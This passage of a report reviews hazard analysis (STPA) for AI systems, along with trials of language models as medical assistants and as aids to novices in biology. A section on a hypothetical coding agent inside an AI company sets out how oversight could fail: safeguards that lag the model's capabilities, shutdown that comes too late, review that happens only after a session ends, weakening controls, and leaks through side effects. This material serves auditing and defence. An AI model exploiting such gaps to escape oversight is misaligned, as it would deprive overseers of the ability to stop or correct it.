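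The paper's error figures come from the economist Angela Kilby, who tested models built from the same kinds of data and features as the most widely used scores. Only 11% of the patients in the top 1% by score were true positives. The top 1% included 37% of all patients who needed the help the score is meant to direct.

Suppose a state scores 100,000 patients and acts on the top 1,000. About 110 of them need help and 890 do not, so there are roughly eight false alarms for every correct one. The 110 are 37% of the roughly 300 patients who need help, so the programme misses about 190. Hazard analysis did not produce these figures, but it helps explain what they mean for patients, because the 890 are the people whom doctors might drop. Jatho and colleagues conclude that auditors need to know whether a system can enter a hazardous state and how often it does, and that the organisation around the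 model has to compensate for errors on this scale.

### Developers as controllers

The same paper applies STPA to face recognition in criminal investigations. The team identified 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. They separated losses to society, such as a loss of justice, from losses to individuals, such as missing out on a job because of a wrongful arrest.

They also treated the development team as a controller whose decisions are commands, so they could apply step three to three phases of the work: framing the problem and choosing data, building the model, and deploying and monitoring it. One command in the first phase is to define measures of success that include social and ethical effects. If developers omit it, investigators may trust the system too much and police may obtain a warrant for the wrong person. In one of their scenarios, the software picks out someone who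 only resembles a suspect, and an unwitting witness confirms the match.

In the last phase, which reads almost like an audit plan, the team lists failures to set a risk tolerance, check the launch criteria, and monitor often enough. They also warn that setting the threshold for corrective alerts too low can cause alarm fatigue, as nurses experience with sepsis alerts.

Jatho and colleagues write that STPA produces scenarios like the mistaken arrest "mechanically, without the need for unstructured reflection". This is hard to reconcile with their warning that the results depend heavily on which experts take part. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA specialist analysed the prescription score, and the team says the sociologist's contribution improved both studies.

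The lists also depart from the handbook. The 21 hazards include "operator error" and "investigator cognitive bias", which Leveson and Thomas would call causes, and the list is at least twice as long as they recommend. An auditor who receives such an analysis should check whether its hazards describe the whole system, because a long list can look thorough while repeating one problem under several names.

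### A guideline for people new to the method

Few AI developers have access to an STPA specialist. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) aimed to write instructions that developers could follow without one. They applied STPA to three systems and used that experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

The first system, under development in the Netherlands, predicts sepsis in premature babies so that doctors can test for it early. The second, in Canada, adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The third generates images from written descriptions, and artists use it to plan videos. The researchers drew three control diagrams for each system, covering activities such as preparing the data,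 building the model and using the result.

They found three main types of unsafe control action:

- **Malfunctions.** An insulin pump fails to release enough insulin, or the sepsis software raises a false alarm.
- **Poor design decisions or misuse.** The team preparing the sepsis data includes variables that reveal whether a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could do well on old records and still give doctors little warning they did not already have.
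- **Poor communication or coordination.** The image generator's developers receive the wrong safety requirements, or have no time to meet them before launch.

Tests of a finished model can catch many malfunctions and some design errors, but finding coordination problems requires asking who communicates with whom. In one diagram of the image generator, a responsible-AI analyst passes safety requirements to a product manager, who passes them on to data scientists. No feedback runs from the data scientists to the analyst, so the analyst may never learn whether the training data met the requirements. An auditor could find the same gap by asking the analyst for the most recent report on the dataset.

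The diagrams also help establish who is responsible for a decision. The sepsis alarm gives doctors feedback if they are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm partly controls them and a wrong decision is no longer theirs alone. Two hospitals that install the same software could therefore need different analyses.

Rismani and colleagues had to adapt STPA in a few places. They found the handbook's typical losses too narrow, so they drew on published lists of harms from algorithms. Their losses for the image generator include loss of creativity and diversity. They also had trouble drawing a boundary around a model, because its developers do not directly control what it learns.

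It is less clear whether newcomers can use the guideline well. The lead author carried out the three analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. Their sources ranged from eight interviews and a 15-person workshop for the image generator to one published paper and a preliminary meeting with a developer for the sepsis alarm. Four graduate students then tried an early draft of the guideline, and the researchers used their comments to clarify its language. Those comments cannot show that beginners would find the hazards that matter or that two beginners would agree.

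Rismani and colleagues also note that arrows for control and feedback do not capture joint decisions or informal influence well, and that a careless or dishonest analysis could give outsiders false assurance. An auditor should therefore treat a completed PHASE report as a set of claims to check.

### Loss of control inside an AI company

More recent studies examine companies that build the most capable models. These studies often focus on loss of control, a term researchers use for anything from an AI agent that nobody can stop in time to humanity's gradual loss of influence over its future.

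Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, argues that nobody can be highly confident that a developer has found all the significant risks unless the developer searched for them systematically. He also answers the complaint that STPA takes too long by citing a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects, and Google estimated that discovering them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the study concerned the reliability of online services, and Google made the estimate in hindsight.

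*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for analysts to use in step four of STPA. The prompts cover each part of a control loop (the controller's decision rules, its picture of the process, the sensors, the actuators and the delays) and link that part to characteristics of AI that could make it fail. The paper applies the prompts to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages. The framework covers only a simple loop in normal operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, systems that modify their own training and systems with no single controller, which include some of the cases that worry AI safety researchers most. Barrett and colleagues say nobody knows whether the framework would work for an AI more capable than people.

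*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller analysis. It considers an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. It defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a generic one, constructed from public documents, laws and research, and it already has safeguards such as activity logs, restricted environments and human review of code.

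Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, the software engineers, and the agent. The team oversees the other two, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent change the company's code. One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities or autonomy of the model in use. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must always be at least strong enough for the model they are meant to contain. Another constraint is that if the model outgrows its safeguards, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do.

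To check whether a company meets this constraint, an auditor should look for dated records. For each version of the model, the company should be able to show when it tested the model's capabilities, which safeguards were active at the time, and who compared the two. A strong score on a capability test is not enough if the safeguards date from the previous model. Carlucci and colleagues think this mismatch could appear overnight, when staff receive a new model before anyone has adjusted the monitoring.

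In one unsafe control action identified in step three, the safety team orders a shutdown of the agent only after it has produced harmful output. The paper suggests that the team may recognise the danger but have to wait for a decision under company procedure, or that the warning may sit in a queue before anyone on the team sees it. The shutdown command works in both cases, so a test of the command alone would miss the delay. Carlucci and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has ended. An auditor should ask for the time between warning and shutdown, measured in drills and in any real incidents.

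The paper supplements STPA with two related methods, one of which is System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a way to find gaps in a written plan. Carlucci and colleagues applied STECA to the safety frameworks that AI companies publish and found several powers with no named holder. For example, the frameworks specify who can expand a model's use but not who can pause or restrict it. They note that companies may have assigned these roles without publishing them. An external auditor can resolve this quickly by asking who holds each power and interviewing that person.

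The other method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to examine how ordinary variation in people's work could combine to create a hazard. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. Meanwhile, the company may grant exceptions to its security rules, drop alerts that never seem to matter and give the same reviewers more code to check. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but together they would weaken every safeguard. An auditor who checks only at one point in time might find all the safeguards in place and miss that they are getting weaker.

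Carlucci and colleagues therefore want companies to record how much agent activity they monitor, how long they take to respond to alerts, how much agent-written code each reviewer handles, and how many exceptions are open and for how long. They propose giving the public summaries and showing an auditor the full data in confidence, because publishing all of it could help attackers.

Nobody has yet checked these findings against a real company's records. The researchers expect other analysts to draw different diagrams and find different hazards. Without operating data, they decline to rank the hazards they found by likelihood or severity. They dropped one pattern, in which the agent leaks information through side effects, because the safeguards they assumed made it unrealistic.

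They also used a language model to draft candidate loss scenarios and a separate instance of the model to group them. They reviewed the model's output in at least one part of the work, but warn that help from a model can skew which scenarios people consider.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools used for hazard analysis. Its hazards include unlogged model calls, results from different model versions combined in one analysis, a tampered system description that skews the findings, and a report issued with unresolved errors. An auditor who receives a hazard analysis written with AI should ask for the logs, the model versions and the original system description.

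*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find an agent's hazards, then enforcing the resulting constraints with software that blocks dangerous flows of information. Agents often read the output of one tool, such as a web search, into the same working text that guides their later actions, so one corrupted result can influence everything that follows. The software would track where information came from and restrict where it can go. For example, it could stop private records from entering an outgoing email, regardless of the model's output. This is still a proposal, but an auditor could check such a rule much more easily than a claim that the model has learned not to disclose private information.

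### A drone that learned to fly

An analyst can draw very little of a trained neural network in step two, because no separate part of it plans the route or avoids trees. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, therefore divided the task instead of the software. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated delivery drone to cross a forest. They split its mission into flying to a point, avoiding obstacles and landing, then tested the drone on one part at a time.

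One hazard was the drone coming too close to an obstacle, so one constraint required it to stay at least 0.25 metres away. Another required the system to detect any breach and act to prevent a collision. In step three, the researchers asked what would happen if the drone failed to avoid an obstacle, swerved when nothing was there, or reacted too late or too weakly.

They looked for loss scenarios by experiment, flying the drone past a tree in stronger and stronger winds:

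| Wind speed (metres per second) | Flights that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attributed most failures to a reaction of the wrong strength.

The flights past a single tree in still air are the clearest example in these studies of a hazard analysis changing the verdict on a test. The success rate counted only whether the drone reached the other side, so all 20 flights succeeded even though the drone broke the 0.25-metre constraint. Without that constraint, nobody would have had a reason to call these flights unsafe.

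Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 metres per second. This contradicts their own constraint, and at the top of that range one flight in 20 failed. Twenty flights is also a very small sample, since a drone with a one-in-ten chance of crashing on each flight would still complete 20 in a row about one time in eight. An auditor should reject the proposed limit or ask the developers to justify a smaller separation.

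The researchers added windy conditions to the training and penalised the drone for flying too close to obstacles. They do not report whether this worked, so the study shows how to find a weakness but not that the method makes the drone safer. Wind is also obvious enough that an engineer who had never heard of STPA might well have thought to test it.

### Missing comparisons and missing outcomes

The other studies also cannot show how many hazards STPA itself revealed, because none of the teams had a second group study the same system with another method or simply discuss it for a day. Anyone who follows the news could have named mistaken arrests as a danger of face recognition, and Jatho and colleagues admit that the failures they discuss are well known. STPA may still be useful for organising known problems and connecting them to the people who can fix them.

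The prescription study has 11 hazards, the face recognition study 21 and the coding-agent study eight, but these counts don't show that face recognition is the most dangerous of the three. Analysts can split one hazard into five or merge five into one, and Jatho and colleagues merged many of theirs.

The research also comes from a small group of people. Dobbe, who had already argued for system safety in AI, helped write PHASE. Sean Fillingham worked on both the 2025 framework for loss of control and the 2026 study of the coding agent. People who choose to spend months on a method usually expect it to be useful, and they may be better at applying it than staff at a hospital or state health department would be.

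No one returned a year later to see whether fewer people came to harm. Jatho and colleagues had no power to change the prescription score, and the company in the coding-agent study is fictional. A follow-up on the score would need to compare a state that adopted the constraints with a similar state that did not, using records of treatment and overdoses in both. Testing whether one method finds hazards that another misses takes much less work, and researchers have begun to run such experiments.

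## Experiments that compare hazard analysis methods

Leveson and Thomas claim that analysts find more causes of accidents with STPA than with older methods, and spend less time and effort. In most comparisons, the older methods are FMEA and fault tree analysis. An auditor who relies on a hazard analysis needs to know whether the claim is true, and whether a second team would have found the same hazards.

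### Three ways to analyse a train door

One example is a controller that opens and closes a train door. Sensors report the door's position, the train's position and any emergency, and the controller sends commands to a motor that moves the door.

An analyst using FMEA starts with the individual parts and works out how their failures would affect the system. The door sensor, for example, could signal "closed" when the door is open, and the train might then leave with the door open. The analyst scores how severe the effect is, how often the failure occurs and how easily staff would detect it, then combines the scores into one number and ranks the failures by it.

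An analyst using a fault tree works downwards from one unwanted event, such as the door opening while the train is moving. The analyst joins the possible causes with "and" or "or" and breaks each one down until it needs no further explanation. Suppose the door opens if the motor fails, or if a false "stopped" signal coincides with a passenger pressing the button. Engineers call the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the event minimal cut sets. Here they are the motor failure alone and the false signal together with the button press. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile.

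An analyst using STPA asks when each command would be unsafe. In the *STPA Primer*, an early manual for the method, the analyst lists the conditions in which a train's door controller might open the doors. Opening them is unsafe if the train has stopped short of the platform and there is no emergency. In an emergency, opening them too late is unsafe. Either can happen without any part failing, so an analyst using FMEA could easily miss both. An analyst using fault trees could find them, but only by starting from the right unwanted event.

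### Twenty-one students in Stuttgart

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the three methods using 21 engineering students at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided the students into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, one on a train door controller, one on a car's anti-lock brakes and one on an aircraft collision-warning system. For each method, a group had two hours of training and then two hours to agree on a list of safety requirements for the software.

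| Average of three reports | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all the types of requirement reported | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes taken | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant, as was the extra time for STPA, but the difference in time between fault trees and FMEA was not. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. They rated STPA as more applicable to software than FMEA, but no other pair differed significantly.

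The result for time contradicts the *STPA Primer*, which says that FMEA takes more effort than STPA on a complex system because an STPA analyst can stop as soon as they find an effective remedy. However, the students were beginners and analysed small systems, so experts working on a large system might get a different result.

The result for requirements is weak evidence for STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no list of correct answers, so they divided the number of requirements in each report by the total across all the groups. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, but they would add up to more if two groups had found the same requirement and the researchers had counted it once in the total. Either no two groups ever found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the researchers counted shared requirements more than once. The group with the longest list therefore gets the highest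 score. The scores cannot show that the STPA groups found anything the others missed, or that their requirements were any good.

The row on types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing inputs or wrong outputs, is more useful. The STPA reports covered 70% of the types on average, and only groups using the other methods found the remaining 30% or so, which is a reason to use more than one method.

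The experiment also produced only nine reports. Since every group used every method, one unusually able group probably doesn't explain the whole result. But only one group applied STPA to each system, so the experiment cannot show whether two groups analyzing the same system with it would have agreed.

### Nuclear plant controls

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body whose members include electricity companies, compared FMEA, fault trees, STPA and two other methods for digital controls in nuclear plants. Engineers at its member companies had complained that the traditional methods did not work as well as they wanted on digital equipment. Ray Torok, a project manager at EPRI, explained the work to advisers of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control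 Systems* (2013).

Torok's example was a check valve, which lets fluid flow in only one direction. An engineer who knows every way the valve can fail still cannot say what a failure would do to the plant without knowing where the valve is. FMEA analysts therefore spend much of their time on failures that do not affect safety. Torok suggested starting from the events that the plant must avoid and using those to decide which components need FMEA. He guessed that this might reduce a 1,000-page analysis to 100 pages. EPRI concluded that no single method was adequate for digital controls, so its comparison supports using STPA alongside older methods more than replacing them.

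*Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, 2021) cites EPRI's study as research independent of STPA's developers. But John Thomas is one of those developers, and the transcript of the 2013 meeting lists him with EPRI's team.

Thomas's own report describes a different kind of test, which the NRC used to find out whether its staff could learn to review hazard analyses that companies submitted. Fifty-nine staff attended seminars and workshops on STPA. In the workshops, the organisers randomly assigned participants to groups of two to eight and described two real nuclear systems. The groups learned only after handing in their results that engineers had already found flaws in both systems, some of which had led to real incidents. According to Thomas, every group found real flaws that the original designers and reviewers had overlooked, and teams of about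 four or more produced the most consistent results.

The groups' findings could be checked against the history of the two systems, a check the Stuttgart experiment lacked. However, every group used STPA, so nobody knows how groups using FMEA or no formal method would have done in the same time. People asked to look for flaws in somebody else's design may well find some whatever method they use. The groups could also consult an STPA expert about the method. Thomas gives no count of false leads and no measure of how closely the groups agreed, so "most consistent" is his impression. His impression is still the best evidence in these studies on whether different teams find the same problems, and it is a reason to be wary of an STPA that one person did alone.

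### Language models as analysts

STPA creates a lot of paperwork. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o a control diagram and lists of losses and hazards, and had it write unsafe control actions and loss scenarios in batches of 50. An engineer then decided which were valid.

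They report high accuracy, whereas in two earlier studies they summarise, about half or less of a model's output was correct. The improvement may come from a better model, from showing it the whole diagram, or from lenient marking. An item counted as incorrect if it was unrelated to the system and its surroundings or if the model had made it up, so an obvious or repetitive item could pass. The test system was an example from the *STPA Handbook*, which has been public since 2018, so GPT-4o may have seen a worked answer in training. More importantly, an engineer who marks only what the model wrote will not learn what it left out.

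*Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes typical errors that models make, such as citing a safety standard that does not apply or does not exist, or writing an untestable constraint like "the system should be safe". The researchers built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a question about a command it has listed. But the model also lists the controllers, and if it forgets one, such as the night nurse, the tool creates no entries for that controller. An auditor should therefore check the control diagram before reading the tables based on it.

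The researchers tried models from five vendors and got between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. The models' answers were hard to compare. One version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models because they had used different names for the same controllers. The researchers then matched entries by the words they shared, but this missed many paraphrases. Matching by meaning raised the measured agreement on losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points.

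A language model used as the judge agreed only modestly with the tool's keyword scanner, so it did not settle the question. Their kappa was 0.39, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In an early result, stronger instructions seemed to make the tool identify more of its own hazards, but this effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the run with fixed settings. An auditor who receives a hazard analysis from a language model should ask for a second run and have a person compare the two.

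### Auditing the analysis

In *Hazard Analysis*, Rebstock (2022) looked for ways the NRC could judge the analyses that companies send it. He found plenty of advice on how to produce a hazard analysis but little on how to review one. Staff in Thomas's workshops similarly complained that the NRC had no criteria for judging analysts' competence or their results. Rebstock also warns that no method can guarantee that analysts will ask all the right questions or answer them correctly.

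In March 2025, SAE International, an engineering standards body, published J3307, which gives reviewers a standard for STPA. It sets out the steps and documents required to claim that an STPA complies, and customers can write the standard into contracts.

At a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2026, Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, described an audit that used the standard. A government had paid for several years of STPA on an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the project was not producing what its sponsor expected, and the sponsor had to decide whether to continue, change course or pause. The reviewers examined:

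- the project's strategy and the way the team carried out STPA
- the losses and hazards
- the control structures
- the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios
- the safety constraints, and whether someone could trace them back through the analysis
- what the programme office, the analysts and neighbouring teams told them in structured interviews

They scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of these, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2 and none scored 3. The other two did not apply. The team had adopted STPA's vocabulary without doing most of the analysis it requires. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality control.

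SAE published the standard after the project had begun, so the scores don't show that the team broke any rule. Thomas and Young teach STPA or advise organisations on it, and their recommendations include training, facilitators and certified practitioners. They say that without the audit's answers, people might have concluded that "STPA doesn't work". Their argument is reasonable, because a team that skips most of a method hasn't tested it. But if advocates explain every disappointing project by saying the team skipped steps, no project can count as evidence against STPA.

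The sponsor learned that it should not rely on this analysis. A high score would have been harder to interpret, because a team can complete every step and still miss a hazard that later kills someone. No published study compares J3307 scores with the accidents or design faults that analysts later missed.

An auditor of an AI company could still copy much of this procedure, especially the interviews, because it can be hard to tell from polished documents that the engineers who built the system never took part in the analysis.

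### What a better trial would measure

As the case studies showed, analysts can split or merge hazards, so the number of hazards is a poor measure of an analysis's quality. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 145 losses and 1,159 hazards for 20 groups of stakeholders. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. GPT-4o then merged the hazards into 50, with some human supervision.

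One of the 50 is that the app recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions", which combines a problem for wildlife with a problem for hikers that needs a different remedy. Another is the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the app, which Leveson and Thomas would treat as a missing safeguard. Rebstock defines a hazard as anything that can go wrong, and his examples include a bakery machine that puts too many chocolate chips in the cookies. Analysts who use different definitions will get different totals for the same system, and a fatal hazard adds no more to a total than an annoying one.

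No outsider judged Hong and colleagues' list, and no second team analysed the app by another method. Hong and colleagues observe that, outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars, most studies of hazard analysis for machine learning only discuss how hazard analysis might be used. The Stuttgart students and the NRC staff analysed conventional control systems. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in which separate teams analyse the same AI system by different methods. The claim that STPA is better than FMEA for AI therefore depends on theory, case studies without a comparison method, and an analogy with conventional systems such as brakes and reactors.

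Such a trial would not have to be very large. The 59 people at the NRC could have formed 14 teams of four, with seven teams using STPA and seven using FMEA after equal training. For an AI system, the researchers could choose a hospital's sepsis alarm and obtain its record of incidents and near misses. This record should be private, because both people and language models may have read about the famous failures. A few more teams could discuss the alarm for the same number of hours without any formal method, to show whether the methods improve the analysis.

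Judges who did not know which method each team had used would group findings that described the same problem in different words, then compare them with the hospital's record of incidents. They would count how many of the serious incidents each team had anticipated, how many of its findings were wrong or trivial, and how often two teams using the same method found the same problem. A team with a short list would do well if it had foreseen that nurses would mute the alarm and miss a later, genuine alert. Some findings would match nothing in the record because the accident had not happened yet, so the judges would have to assess those on their merits or ask the hospital to test them.

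## What tests of models and systems can show

A hazard analysis produces a list of constraints, and someone must then check whether the system meets them. For a chatbot that members of the public ask about their symptoms, one hazard is that someone with a dangerous illness stays at home after using it. Suppose the developer tells the auditor that the model scores 90% on medical licensing exam questions. Using that score as evidence about the hazard requires several assumptions, and an auditor can check each of them.

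### From a score to a hazard

The auditor should begin with the claim that the test score is meant to support. Exam questions can directly test the claim that "the model knows a lot of medicine", but not the claim that "people who use the chatbot seek care in time". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) divides the claims that outside evaluators test into three groups: what a model is capable of, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. Each group needs a different kind of test. To learn whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, testers should give it good tools and a generous budget. To compare two models, they should give both the same tools and budget, even if one could do better with different tools or a different budget.

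The auditor also needs to know the exact configuration tested. Models now usually work inside a harness, software that gives them instructions, tools and memory and lets them retry after a mistake. Scores can depend heavily on the harness and on the budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. The score at the smaller budget was accurate for that budget but understated what an attacker using more tokens could achieve.

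Test conditions can also differ from the conditions of use. An exam question supplies every relevant fact in medical language, but a frightened person at home may not mention their stiff neck. If the developer has defined an operational design domain (the conditions in which the system is designed to work), the auditor can check whether the test covered it.

The last step connects the measured quantity to the hazard. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) describes this connection as a chain. A part of the system has an attribute, such as the model's readiness to recommend emergency care, and a measure puts a number on it. A criterion sets the limit beyond which the number indicates a hazard, and the hazard can lead to harm that people experience. The chatbot's developer would therefore need evidence that exam scores are related to whether people seek care, and a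 score below which it would withdraw the product.

### What 791 measures cover

Developers rarely have either. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to assess whether AI systems follow ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They recorded which part of the system each measure applied to and which hazard and harm it could indicate. Two of the researchers also worked on the PHASE guideline, so they approached the literature as advocates of system safety.

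Of the 791 measures, 453 (57%) examined the model and 337 (43%) its output. Only 201 (25%) examined how people interact with the output, and 128 (16%) examined the data. Some measures fall into more than one category. Few covered the full system, and most of those dealt with its energy use or emissions.

| Main harm | Measures | An example | The hazard it could signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to people's relationships, privacy, control or well-being | 231 | How often users accept the system's suggestions | Users rely on it too much |
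| Damage to society or the environment | 205 | How well users say they understand the system | Users misread its reasoning |
| Lost resources or opportunities | 198 | Loan approvals in one group relative to another | One group gets fewer loans |
| Demeaning or missing portrayals of a group | 104 | The share of results that show each group | The results leave a group out |
| Worse service for some groups | 53 | Accuracy for each group | The system works badly for some users |

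The counts reflect what researchers have chosen to measure, which may have little to do with how common each harm is. Rismani and colleagues found no measures of technology-facilitated violence, for example, or of political or cultural damage to society.

Only 213 of the measures (27%) came with a criterion, and few of the papers that gave one discussed where the threshold should be. One familiar rule requires a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. An auditor can apply it in minutes, but a company could pass while rejecting well-qualified people from every group.

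Most importantly, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced. The hazards in the table are the team's interpretation of what each measure could indicate, so even these links are mostly untested. The team searched databases for papers up to August 2023 and concentrated on systems built for particular applications. Later work on general-purpose models may have filled some of the gaps.

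### What happens when people use the model

Researchers can test part of the chain by giving a model to people and comparing their results with the model's own. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

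When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

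The transcripts help explain the drop. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, so some of the loss came from conversations in which they mentioned none. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. The models' advice also varied unpredictably with wording. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

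Some of the measured drop may come from the scoring. One correct condition was enough to earn credit, and participants listed only 1.33 on average, so they had fewer chances to be right than a model that gave a longer list. But this cannot explain the errors in choosing a response, because each response was a single choice from the same five options.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 licensing-exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. Models scored above 80% on some sets of questions even though participants succeeded less than 20% of the time in the matching scenarios. They then had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well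 people did.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher on the exam questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Another limitation is that the participants were healthy people imagining an illness. Still, a developer who wants to rely on an exam score has this trial's finding to answer, and could do so by repeating the trial with its current model.

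The other trial examined whether models might help people too much. Models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, so researchers feared that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026; not the team that analysed the hiking app) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

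Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences, and novices may have lacked the knowledge to notice.

The models may still have made a difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis chosen after seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. The models are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case.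 They point out that newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors, that novices will probably get better at using models, and that extra tools could make a model more helpful. However, the trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials.

The written tests overstated the benefit to patients in Bean and colleagues' trial. They also seem to have overstated the danger in the laboratory, though there were too few successes to be sure. An auditor therefore can't correct for the absence of a user by raising or lowering every score.

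### What zero failures can prove

Developers often report that a system passed every test. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. Suppose that testers run n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability of failure p. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, such a run would be unlikely, so statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

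(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The bound at 95% confidence is therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use the system a million times a day, the result is compatible with anything from no failures to 1,000 a day. To lower that upper limit to one failure a day, testers would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 a day.

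*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the same reasoning, their true rate could still have been as high as about 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate.

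Real cars will have some fatal crashes, and estimating the rate precisely takes much longer. If the true rate matched that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths along the way. The same hundred cars would need 400 years to drive that far. Less severe events are easier to count. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars did no worse than human drivers.

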